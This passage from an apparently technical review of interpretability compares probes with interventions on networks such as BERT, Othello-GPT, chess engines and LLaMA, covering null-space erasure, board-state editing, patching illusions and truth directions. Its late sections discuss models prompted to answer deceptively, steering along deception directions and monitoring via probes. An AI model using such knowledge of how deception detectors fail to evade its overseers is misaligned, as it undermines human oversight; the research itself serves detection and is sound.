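| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
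| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

BERT appears to use part of speech, since removing it hurt performance far more than removing random directions did. A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always guessing the most common label, but removing that information did no harm. This suggests that BERT does not use phrase boundaries at this layer, though it may have used them in an earlier one.

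Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of removal was close to zero. Elazar and colleagues concluded that probe accuracy does not indicate how much a property matters. The phrase-boundary results support this, but the correlation is weak evidence. Properties that had more directions removed always showed more damage. The number removed ranged from 22 to 738 and depends partly on how many labels a property has. Subtracting the damage from removing random directions raises the rank correlation to about 0.6. With only six properties, either correlation could easily be due to chance. Elazar and colleagues also warn against comparing the importance of properties when the amounts removed differ so much.

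They repeated the experiment with the words hidden, which is closer to how BERT was trained. Removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both reduced BERT's accuracy to 4.67%, so that comparison provides no evidence about grammar. The results for part of speech were more informative. When the coarse part-of-speech tags were removed, accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82% to 17%, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43% to 34%. BERT began to put content words where function words belonged, for example "rotate" instead of "and". One would expect such errors from a model without part-of-speech information, and they are more convincing evidence than the overall drop in accuracy.

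### What the removal leaves and what it damages

Null-space projection removes only the information that a linear probe can detect. When Elazar and colleagues used it to erase coarse part-of-speech tags from one of BERT's first seven layers, with the input words unmasked, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points of accuracy. The later layers must have rebuilt the tags from information that the projection left in place.

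The method can also remove too much. In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe can rely on other features even when the features that represent the property are enough for perfect accuracy. The usual training methods favour the boundary farthest from the nearest examples, so the probe will give some weight to any other feature that helps to separate those examples.

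A two-number version of their example shows the consequences. Suppose the first number represents a person's profession and the second their gender, and a classifier predicts the profession from the sign of the first number. It makes no use of gender. Because the two are correlated in the data, a probe for gender learns the direction (0.6, 0.8) instead of (0, 1). Take two people in the same profession, (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1). Removing the probe's direction gives

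(0.5, 1) → (−0.16, 0.12)

(0.5, −1) → (0.8, −0.6)

The classifier now assigns them to different professions. Someone who saw its accuracy fall would conclude that it had been using gender, when the removal actually introduced gender into the number it takes as input. In experiments on real and artificial text data, Kumar and colleagues found that the damage grew with the correlation between the property and the task, until the classifier did no better than chance.

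Removing random directions does not guard against this, because random directions have no special connection with the correlated feature. As another check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the erased labels back and retrained its last step. This restored its accuracy in full for coarse part of speech, but only to 74% for grammatical relations, so the removal must have taken out other information as well. Even a full recovery would not show that only the target information was removed. In the example above, a retrained classifier that was given each person's gender could work out the original first number, so the check would not reveal the damage.

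Better methods of erasure now exist. Lepori and colleagues used LEACE, which also removes linearly decodable information and which they considered the best method available in 2023. They compared it, on an arithmetic network, with their own method, which looks for a small set of weights whose output varies with a chosen quantity and then removes them. Removing the weights for the number that both tasks needed ruined both tasks, while removing those for a number that only one task needed ruined that task but left the network partly able to do the other. Erasure with LEACE did not show this difference, possibly because it edits the stream that all the computations share, whereas their method removes part of a single computation. However, the weights their method removes may also be used in other computations.

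Gradients offer a way to check a probe's direction without removing anything. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, calculated how much of the model's sensitivity lies along the directions that a probe uses. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to an activation vector, and the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span what the probe reads, then

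share = Σ‖Uᵀg‖² / Σ‖g‖²

They compared this share with what random directions would give, subtracted the corresponding result for a control task, and tracked it through the training of two Pythia language models. Probe accuracy usually rose and stayed high. For part of speech, the sensitivity peaked early and then declined, though it stayed above the control. The output can therefore become less sensitive to a property that a probe still reads just as well.

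### Predicting the activations from the grammar

Part of the difficulty with probes is that properties overlap. A probe may seem to find part of speech when it has only found the word. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, approach this by turning the probe round. Their *encoding probe* predicts the activations from a list of properties, using linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The score is the share of the variation in the activations that it fails to explain:

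U = (sum of squared errors) / (total sum of squares)

They then leave out one group of properties and measure how much U rises. For example, if all the properties leave 40% unexplained, and leaving out grammar raises this to 45%, then grammar accounts for 5 percentage points that the other properties can't explain.

In BERT, leaving out either the words' fastText vectors or the grammatical properties raised U, and leaving out the vectors raised it more. BERT's activations therefore vary with grammar in ways that word identity does not explain. This addresses the worry about memorised words better than an ordinary probe can. It does not quite prove that BERT encodes grammar, however, because the grammatical properties included the word's position and the length of the sentence, which could account for some of the rise in U.

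The encoding probe and an ordinary probe can also rank properties differently by prominence. In wav2vec2, a speech model, ordinary probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but the speech sound explained more of the variation in the activations than the speaker did. Comparing the accuracies does not show which property is more prominent, because the tasks differ in difficulty and in number of labels.

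The result depends on which properties are listed and how detailed each description is. A linear regression will also miss nonlinear relationships. Like an ordinary probe, the encoding probe measures activations without changing them, so it cannot show whether the network uses a property.

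## The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello from a list of the moves so far. Its training data included no description of the board. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) used probes to read the state of the board from the model's activations. When they changed the activations to represent a different board state, the predicted moves changed to match it. Many researchers now treat a probe combined with a successful intervention as strong evidence that a network both encodes and uses a piece of knowledge.

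### Reading the board

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the mover's colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the current colours of discs, which may have changed several times.

Othello-GPT has eight layers and a residual stream of 512 numbers. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre, which hold discs from the start. Li and colleagues trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this, because the error rate rose only to 0.02% when they picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game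 that began with it from the training data.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty, and trained the same kinds of probe on a copy of the network with random weights. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Random weights | Trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| One hidden layer | 25.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" would be wrong 47% of the time. Probes on the random network did better because its activations still contain some information about which moves the players have made. Adding a hidden layer to these probes barely helped, so the probe was not computing the board by itself. Li and colleagues concluded that the trained network encodes the board in a non-linear form.

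### Changing the board

To find out whether the network uses the board, Li and colleagues changed one square at a time:

1. They ran the network on an unfinished game and chose a new state for one square, for example black instead of white on E6.
2. After the fourth layer, they took the activation vector x at the latest move and adjusted it by gradient descent until the probe read the new board. Each step was x ← x − α ∂L/∂x, where L is the probe's error on the new board and α is the step size.
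3. They ran the next layer. Because that layer also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves, it can partly restore the old board, so they repeated the edit after every remaining layer.
4. They took the N moves with the highest scores, where N is the number of legal moves on the new board, and counted the illegal moves included and the legal moves left out.

Across 1,000 boards that legal play can reach, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the original predictions scored against the new boards. Each wrong move counts twice because it takes the place of a legal one, so at most 6% of cases had any error. Across another 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average was 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59. The network cannot have memorised the right moves for these boards, since no training game had led to one.

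The same intervention produces a *latent saliency map*. For a predicted move with probability p, Li and colleagues changed each square s in turn and recorded the new probability p_s:

score of square s = p − p_s

A latent saliency map for Othello-GPT scores the squares of a board that appears only in the activations, whereas an ordinary saliency map would score the earlier moves, which are the network's inputs. In the network trained on random games, the squares that made a move legal scored highly, and the others almost always scored lower. The rules of Othello determine which squares those are, so researchers can check the map against a known answer, which they can rarely do with a saliency map of a photograph.

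In maps of a second network, trained on games from human championships, many squares that had nothing to do with legality also scored highly. This makes sense if the network has learnt something about strategy, but no rule determines which squares should matter to a strong move. The edits to this network are also less certain, because its best probe misclassified 9.4% of squares.

### Mine and yours

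Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that a linear probe could recover the board state from Othello-GPT's activations when each disc was labelled "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" if it belonged to the opponent. The probe reached 99.6% accuracy at the best layer, while a linear probe for black and white never exceeded 75%.

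The labels matter because a disc's color depends on both whose disc it is and whose turn it is. Let m be +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m × t = 1, so the pair (m, t) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for a black disc and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for a white one. The two black cases average to (0, 0), and so do the two white cases, so no weighted sum of m and t can separate black from white. A probe with a hidden layer can separate them because it can compute m × t.

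A linear probe for colour can still recognise empty squares, because a square stays empty until its move appears in the list. If the probe identifies every empty square and guesses the colour of the rest, its error rate will be about 24%, close to what both groups measured.

The linear probe's failure showed only that the activations did not encode black and white linearly. With the pieces labelled differently, the same information was linear, so the non-linear probe had correctly detected the information but was misleading about its form. Nanda and colleagues warn researchers against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

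The new labels also made editing much simpler. Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of the probe's direction to the residual stream at every layer, without gradient descent. The model then averaged 0.10 errors when they changed a disc's colour and 0.02 when they erased a disc, compared with about 2.7 without an edit. They also found attention heads that attend only to every other move, and therefore to the moves of one player. This supports the new labels without relying on a probe.

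The board does not account for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, the correct set of legal moves sometimes appeared at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this became more common towards the end. Few empty squares remain by then and many of them are legal, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several circuits for predicting legal moves.

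### One board or many local rules

Later studies have repeated the main result in other networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games at once. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour. Directions from a probe for standard Othello could edit the network's internal board in this variant almost as well as the variant's own directions. Another experiment kept the rules but scrambled which token stood for which square. The probe directions for the two versions seemed unrelated, with a cosine similarity of 0.03 (1 would mean identical directions). A rotation raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions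 rotated in the same way. The network apparently uses one format for the board, regardless of the tokens or the exact rules.

The probes for 64 squares with three states each give 192 separate directions, with no apparent board layout. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) describes a probe built from one vector for each square and one for each state. It reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters instead of 98,304, and the arrangement of the square vectors reflected the rows and columns of the board. Choosing between three states takes only two directions per square, which already reduces 98,304 parameters to 65,536, so only the remaining reduction reflects something that the squares share. Edits to several squares at once worked with both kinds of probe, so they do not favour either description.

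Other researchers have found many small rules in how the network computes and uses the board. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, cite a neuron from earlier work that follows one of them. If the last move was A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours". The rule ignores who owned the discs on B4 and C4, so it must sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the network have to correct it.

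Singh and colleagues searched for such neurons automatically by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron's activation. In the layer they call layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. They then chose a pattern of discs that makes a given move legal and zeroed the neurons whose trees showed a response to it. The move's probability fell by 0.057 on average when that pattern made it legal, and by 0.031 when a different pattern did. It fell below 1% of its original value in only 5.8% of cases with the chosen pattern and 1.5% of cases with a different one. The neurons therefore help predict the moves they seem to be for, but other mechanisms must also support those moves.

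A coherent board is compatible with a collection of local rules, because the activations encode the board and the network uses the rules to produce and read it. A person would update the board after each move, but a transformer with eight layers has only eight sequential steps, too few for a game of up to 60 moves, so it has to work out much of the board in parallel.

The distinction matters more for claims about the rules of the game. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) presents Othello-GPT as having learnt an internal model of the board and the rules. The evidence for a model of the board is strong. But if the network checks legality with hundreds of neurons that each recognise a few patterns, it may not represent the general rule anywhere, and unusual positions could match none of the patterns.

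### An edit through a dormant pathway

An intervention is meant to rule out the possibility that a probe has found information the network does not use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that it can fail to do this when researchers patch along a direction. Such a patch takes an activation vector h and replaces only the part along v, a direction of length 1, with the corresponding part of h′, the vector from another run:

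patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h)v

Suppose the input x is +1 or −1, and a hidden layer has three units, a, b and c. Unit a equals x but has no effect on the output. Unit b is always 0, and unit c equals x. The output is 2b + c, so it normally equals x, but changing b would change it. Suppose we then run the network on x = +1 and patch in the values of a and b from a run on x = −1, leaving c alone.

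| What the patch replaces | Values of (a, b) afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0) | +1 |
| a | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| b | (1, 0) | +1 |
| Both a and b | (−1, 0) | +1 |
| The part along the diagonal, v = (0.71, 0.71) | (0, −1) | −1 |

The part of (1, 0) along v is 0.71, and the part of (−1, 0) is −0.71, so the last patch moves the pair by −1.41 along v, which is (−1, −1). This sets b to −1, and the output becomes 2 × (−1) + 1 = −1. The difference in a determines how far the pair moves, and the move changes b, which affects the output. Makelov and colleagues call b's direction *dormant* because it never varies in normal runs. The output changes as if the patch had replaced the network's record of x, although the real record, in c, is still +1.

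They found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the name-completion task. They looked for a direction that encodes which name came first, using *distributed alignment search*, which finds a direction by gradient descent on the effect of patching it. They searched one MLP layer that earlier work had found unimportant for the task, and the residual stream just after it. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction above 100% means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

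| What they patched | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, minus the part that later weights ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All the activations at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP layer, most of the effect depended on activations that cannot influence the output, and replacing the whole layer did not help. Because the layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 numbers, at least 2,304 dimensions of their activity have no effect. Makelov and colleagues found an effective direction even after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, which contain no information about names.

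This also helps explain why editing a fact can succeed at a layer where causal tracing does not locate it. Makelov and colleagues found that ROME edits in layers 20 to 35 of GPT-2 XL closely resembled interventions along a single direction, and that these interventions stopped working without the part that later weights ignore.

### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected to calling these effects illusions. Several of them had developed distributed alignment search. They mainly argued that the test in the second row of the table can reject the right answer. In the small example, c carries x, but part of its direction has no effect on the output, because raising c by 2 and lowering b by 1 cancel out. Without that part, patching c has only 20% of its original effect.

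The 20% figure comes from leaving the shortened direction at its reduced length. Rescaling it to length 1 restores the patch's full effect, but it does the same for the diagonal patch, so neither version of the test can distinguish the two in this network.

Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak. The patch in the MLP layer made the model choose the other name only 4.2% of the time, compared with about 70% for a direction they trained in the residual stream. They regard the 4.2% result as a failure to find anything. In the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Training on one pair may only produce a direction that makes the model give the other answer, so each direction should be tested on facts it wasn't trained on.

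Both groups agree that the MLP layer has little or no role in the name task and disagree mainly about what to call a patch that works there anyway. Wu and colleagues are right that the test is unreliable by itself. Makelov and colleagues have better evidence, which is that patching the whole layer fails and that a patch can succeed even with random weights. They accept that the layer could contain two real signals that normally cancel, but it would be strange if this were true of nearly every MLP layer between two communicating parts of a network, as their argument implies.

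This problem is less likely to affect the edits to Othello-GPT. Researchers made them in the residual stream, which every later layer reads, and Makelov and colleagues recommend searching there for that reason. The directions also came from probes trained to read the board, not from a search for whatever would change the predicted moves. A probe's direction could still include a dormant part by accident, but that accident would be unlikely to produce the right legal moves on thousands of different boards. Even so, the edits do not show that Othello-GPT predicts moves only from its representation of the board, and the endgame results suggest that it also predicts them in other ways.

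### Chess and similar games

Researchers have probed networks that play chess and other games for human concepts as well as the state of the board. Pálsson and Björnsson review this work in *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, probes could read the balance of material early in training and subtler chess concepts later. A network for the board game Hex encoded short-term endgame plans in its final layers and longer-term ones in its middle layers. In a Go network, simple patterns were easier to read in early layers and concepts taken from human commentary in later ones.

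Pálsson and Björnsson tested how much six such concepts matter to play in the small network that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. For each concept, they trained a new network without any positions containing that concept, and played 9,000 games between the new network and the normal version. Chess players measure strength in Elo points, and a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%.

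| Concept missing from training | Loss in Elo points |
|---|---|
| Only one side has a queen | 31.6 |
| Only one side has a pair of bishops | 21.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of rooks | 11.7 |
| Only one side has a pair of knights | 10.0 |
| Each side has one bishop, on opposite colours | 6.7 |
| Five pawns on dark squares | 1.8 |

Probes detected the bishop pair and the knight pair with almost the same accuracy, although the bishop pair mattered about twice as much. Across the six concepts, a linear probe's accuracy correlated at 0.69 with the loss in strength. The drop in a probe's accuracy when the concept was missing from training correlated more strongly with that loss, at 0.83 for the linear probe and 0.92 for a probe that was a small neural network. These correlations are rough because they come from only six concepts.

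Training a network without examples of a concept also differs from editing its activations. It shows whether those examples help a network learn to play well, but not where a normally trained network encodes the concept or whether it uses that encoding in a given position. Leaving out positions with a queen advantage may also remove examples of attack and defence that have little to do with counting queens.

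Jenner, Kapur and colleagues provide some more direct evidence in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They report that the network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess program, represents the best future moves and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. *The Weight of Silence* (2026), a study of chess reasoning, argues that a single type of intervention is weak evidence because its effect may come from side effects of the change. It therefore applies six interventions of increasing severity to the same activations. The same precaution would be sensible for the concepts in AlphaZero.

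## Probes and interventions compared on the same network

In Othello-GPT, the board state could be decoded from the network's activations with a probe, and editing the activations along the probe's directions changed the predicted moves to match the edited board. Researchers have since used both probes and interventions on many other networks, and the two methods often give conflicting results.

### A network that counts objects

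In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang fine-tuned a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles on a grid. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and gives each patch a token. An extra token, CLS, collects information from the others, and the classifier uses CLS to predict the count. The model had 12 layers and counted up to ten objects with 100% accuracy.

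One experiment used an image with two objects, A and B, and a copy with B removed. The model correctly counted two objects in the original and one in the copy. Activations were then copied from one run to the other, one layer at a time.

| What they copied | Change in the answer | Layers where it worked |
|---|---|---|
| B, into the run without B | 1 to 2 | Early |
| The empty patches where B had been, into the run with B | 2 to 1 | Early |
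| A, from the two-object run into the one-object run | 1 to 2 | Middle |
| A, from the one-object run into the two-object run | 2 to 1 | Middle |
| CLS, from the two-object run into the one-object run | 1 to 2 | Final |
| CLS, from the one-object run into the two-object run | 2 to 1 | Final |

The results for A are surprising because A is in both images, so copying its activation does not add or remove an object. By the middle layers, A's token must contain some information about the rest of the image.

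Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to predict the count from an object token, a background token or CLS. All three did badly in the early layers. In the middle layers, the probe on CLS passed 90% accuracy, although patching CLS there did not change the answer. The probe on object tokens was still inaccurate in the middle layers, where patching those tokens did change the answer. It passed 90% only in the final layers, where patching them no longer had any effect.

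Huang and Chang suggest that attention explains the pattern. In the early layers, an object token matters because it shows that something is at that position. In the middle layers, attention reads from the object tokens and writes to CLS. CLS already holds a fairly good estimate of the count, but attention is still adding to it, so a patch there does not last. By the final layers, this transfer has finished, and the count remains in the object tokens but is no longer used. Huang and Chang call this account preliminary, and they did not test it by cutting the attention links.

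The mismatch in the middle layers may come partly from the probe's task. The patch only had to move the answer between 1 and 2, while the probe had to choose among ten counts. Suppose A's token showed perfectly whether any other object was present, and nothing else. Copying it could change 1 to 2. But a probe could identify only the images with one object and would have to guess among nine counts for the rest, so its accuracy would be

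10% + 90% × 1/9 = 20%

Huang and Chang removed two squares from an image of three objects, leaving only a rectangle. When they copied the rectangle's activation from the full image into the run on the edited image, the model's answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3. The middle-layer tokens may therefore hold part of the count, which would register as a near failure on a ten-way probe.

The result for the final layers is easier to accept, partly because the network's design nearly guarantees it. After the last attention step, no information in an object token can reach the CLS token. The study used only one trained model, 20 pairs of images, and simple shapes that line up exactly with the patches.

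### One attention link between brackets

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on strings of nested brackets such as ([{}]). The *depth* is the number of brackets currently open, which runs 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 in this string. The *top of the stack* is the most recently opened bracket that is still open, and it determines which closing bracket can come next.

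In the harder versions of the task, a linear probe explained 71–89% of the variance in depth, but removing the depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce accuracy. At a closing bracket, the second-layer head gave about 98% of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that link lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, while blocking a random link lowered it by 1.4.

This is very good evidence that the model needs the link. The evidence that it does not use depth is weaker, because the accuracy measure covers only closing brackets at least ten positions after their partners. Choosing the right type of bracket at those positions depends on the top of the stack. Depth would help to predict when a string can end or when it must close a bracket because it has reached the maximum depth, but the measure does not test either prediction.

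Where the ablation is applied also matters. The probes read the stream after the last layer, and the ablation appears to act there too, after both attention heads have run. Sharma and colleagues also removed probe directions from the queries and keys that the second head uses to match brackets. This reduced the head's attention to the correct bracket by 78 to 89 percentage points, and they conclude that the directions probably help the head find the matching bracket. But they did not compare this with removing random directions, and removing eight random directions from the base model's 64-dimensional stream lowered accuracy by 49 points. So it is unclear how much the head depends on the directions the probes found.

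The location of the link also depended on the training run. One model that started from different random weights did the matching in its first layer and was about as accurate. The location also varied among models trained to make verbs agree with their subjects. Blocking the second-layer link from verb to subject reduced accuracy to chance in three runs out of four. In the fourth, some of the information travelled through the first layer, so accuracy fell to chance only when the links in both layers were blocked.

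### Reading and steering along the same direction

*Steering* means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations, as in the edits to Othello-GPT. In *Lagged Coupling*, Xun (2026) tried steering at eight points in the training of six Pythia language models, with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. By step 1,000 of 143,000, the probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model. AUROC is the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

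Steering along the same directions did no better than steering along random ones in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training step. It pushed the answer the wrong way in four, all within the first 2,000 steps, and helped in one. If the test statistic followed a normal distribution, about two of the 48 would appear different from random steering by chance.

In the 12-billion-parameter model, the signal along the probe direction grew 57-fold during training, and the AUROC of the model's own answers rose from 0.524 to 0.909. Steering was still ineffective at the end of training.

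Xun describes this as representations becoming readable before they become causal. The claim that they become readable is well supported, but no steering effect was significant at the end of training in any model, so there is little evidence that the directions ever became causal. Xun's two preregistered hypotheses, about how control would develop with model size and training time, both had indeterminate results. A repeat on two OLMo-2 models gave only weak support. In the two largest Pythia models, the measurement noise was about twice the largest effect in the study, so small real effects could have gone unnoticed. The probes also scored 0.99 after less than 1% of model training, which suggests that they may have been picking up the wording of the prompts.

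Steering can work much better than this. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) looked for directions that represent membership, such as "part of Germany". To test them on the prompt "Paris is part of", they subtracted the direction for France and added the one for Germany at every layer. The edit counted as a success if it made "Germany" more probable than "France". In Llama 3.1 8B, edits of this kind succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 0.14% for random changes of the same size.

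The table compares how often they could read the right category from the activations with how often steering succeeded.

| Domain | Llama 3.2 3B, read | Llama 3.2 3B, steered | Qwen3 14B, read | Qwen3 14B, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 76% | 63% | 76% | 55% |
| Research topics | 69% | 14% | 58% | 12% |
| Persons | 92% | 69% | 85% | 25% |
| Organisations | 96% | 75% | 90% | 46% |
| Organisms | 90% | 65% | 80% | 12% |

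In Qwen3 14B, organisms were slightly easier to read with probes than locations were, but steering worked more than four times as often for locations. In Llama 3.1 8B, directions learnt in one domain could often still be used to read categories in another, but they rarely steered the model there.

When steering worked, it sometimes changed related answers too. When Sakata and colleagues steered a model to place the city of Tiberias in Morocco instead of Israel, the model also became more likely to answer Northern Africa than Western Asia, and Africa than Asia. A direction that only made the word "Morocco" more likely might not have had this effect. The success of such edits varied a lot between domains and models.

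### Agreement at one layer

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a case in which a probe and an ablation agree. They studied Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both images and text. They computed the direction between its average text embedding and its average image embedding, then removed that direction from the activations while the model worked on text alone. The effect was largest at layer 5, where accuracy on following a described walk fell by 27.6 percentage points and accuracy on logical expressions rose by 5.6. At the same layer, a probe given only the position along this direction distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy.

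The ablation is convincing, since none of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. The probe adds rather little evidence. It averaged 98% in layers 7 to 15, so it could not have singled out layer 5, and at layer 5 it was only about one standard deviation better than probes on random directions. The two tasks also use different words, such as "left" and "forward" in one and "True" and "and" in the other, so a probe can separate them without any information about space.

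Probing and ablation give conflicting results in other models. In Qwen3-VL-8B, at the layer where ablation had the largest effect, a probe on the direction that affected spatial reasoning distinguished the tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. In the part of BAGEL that handles image understanding, a probe on the corresponding direction reached 73% accuracy, but removing the direction did no particular damage to performance on spatial tasks.

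Zhang and colleagues then used a better probe target. Within the walking task alone, the probe predicted whether the walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point. In the model Emu3, it was right 90% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Yet Emu3 answered only 12–18% of the same problems correctly. They take this to mean that the model has the information but fails to use it. A simpler explanation is that Emu3 may often have failed to give a usable answer, since the problems ask whether the walker returns to the start, and guessing yes or no should do far better than 18%. The probe also worked best at the embedding layer, which is too early for the model to have followed the walk.

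### Finding a truth direction

Most of the practical interest in this question concerns truth. A *truth direction* is a direction in a language model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. The simplest way to find one is to run the model on many statements of each kind, save the activations at the last token, and subtract the averages:

w = (average for true statements) − (average for false statements)

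A new statement counts as true if w · h is above some threshold. Another common method is to train an ordinary linear probe.

Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark did the best-known work comparing probes and interventions on the same network in 2023, using LLaMA-2 models. *MURANO* (2026), which presents software for such experiments, repeated one of their interventions. The intervention used a direction derived from statements about cities, such as which country a city is in, and their negations. The model preferred "TRUE" to "FALSE" more strongly for true statements than for false ones. Adding the direction to the activations for false statements closed 88% of this gap, and subtracting it from the activations for true statements closed 98%. Marks and Tegmark had reported 85% and 97%. This direction can therefore change the model's answer as well as predict whether a statement is true.

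A truth probe might only be responding to wording. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) checked this with a classifier that used only the words, not the activations. Trained on statements about cities and tested on negated statements about Spanish translations, the classifier scored 50%, which is chance. The published probes scored 96% and 99% on the same test in two sizes of LLaMA-2. When trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements, the probes scored only 7% (almost every label was reversed) and 55%.

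Negation can cause the same reversal. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found probes that were almost perfect on simple facts from layer 4 onward, but in layers 4 to 10 they reversed true and false on the negated versions of those facts. Such a probe would call "Paris is not in France" true. One possible reason is that the early layers represent whether "Paris" and "France" belong together, which matches truth only when the statement isn't negated. The problem disappeared in the middle layers. High accuracy on one kind of statement is therefore not enough to show that a direction represents truth.

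### Which parts of the direction affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, each with its own direction d_i. They ranked the features by alignment with the direction w of a truth probe, |w · d_i|, and again by the gradient of the model's answer. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

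They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed.

| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Chosen by contribution to the probe's output | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

A feature's alignment with the probe, w · d_i, is a poor guide to its contribution to the probe's output because it ignores how active the feature is. The gradient alone has the same weakness. The contribution is f_i × (w · d_i), where f_i is the feature's activation. A feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 5 contributes 1.5.

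The paper's title is stronger than its results support. Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the direction does affect behaviour. But Tiwari and colleagues could not tell from the probe's weights alone which parts of the direction were responsible. Removing the features high in both rankings also did not make the model honest. In one test, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. They studied only one model and one layer in detail.

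*Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a truth probe that distinguished true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy in the language model Minerva-7B. Removing the probe's direction did not restore the right answer in any of the 25 prompts where the model had suppressed it, while removing the direction of the false answer's token restored it in 11. The comparison is a little unfair to the probe, because information that a premise is false is not enough to determine which word would be right.

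The apparent effect of an intervention also depends on which behaviour researchers measure. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct along directions for deception. On a set of role-playing scenarios, the strongest setting moved the model's judgement of honest transcripts 35% of the way towards its judgement of deceptive ones. The model's own replies changed much less. Another language model rated their deceptiveness from 1 to 10, and the average moved by at most 1.3 points from 6.7. Marks and Tegmark also measured a model's verdict on a statement, so their success does not show that the same direction controls whether a model lies.

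### Monitoring without a cause

Someone who only wants to detect a behaviour may not need to know its cause. In the toy network with three hidden units, for example, an observer could have identified the input from h2 every time, although nothing in the network used h2's value.

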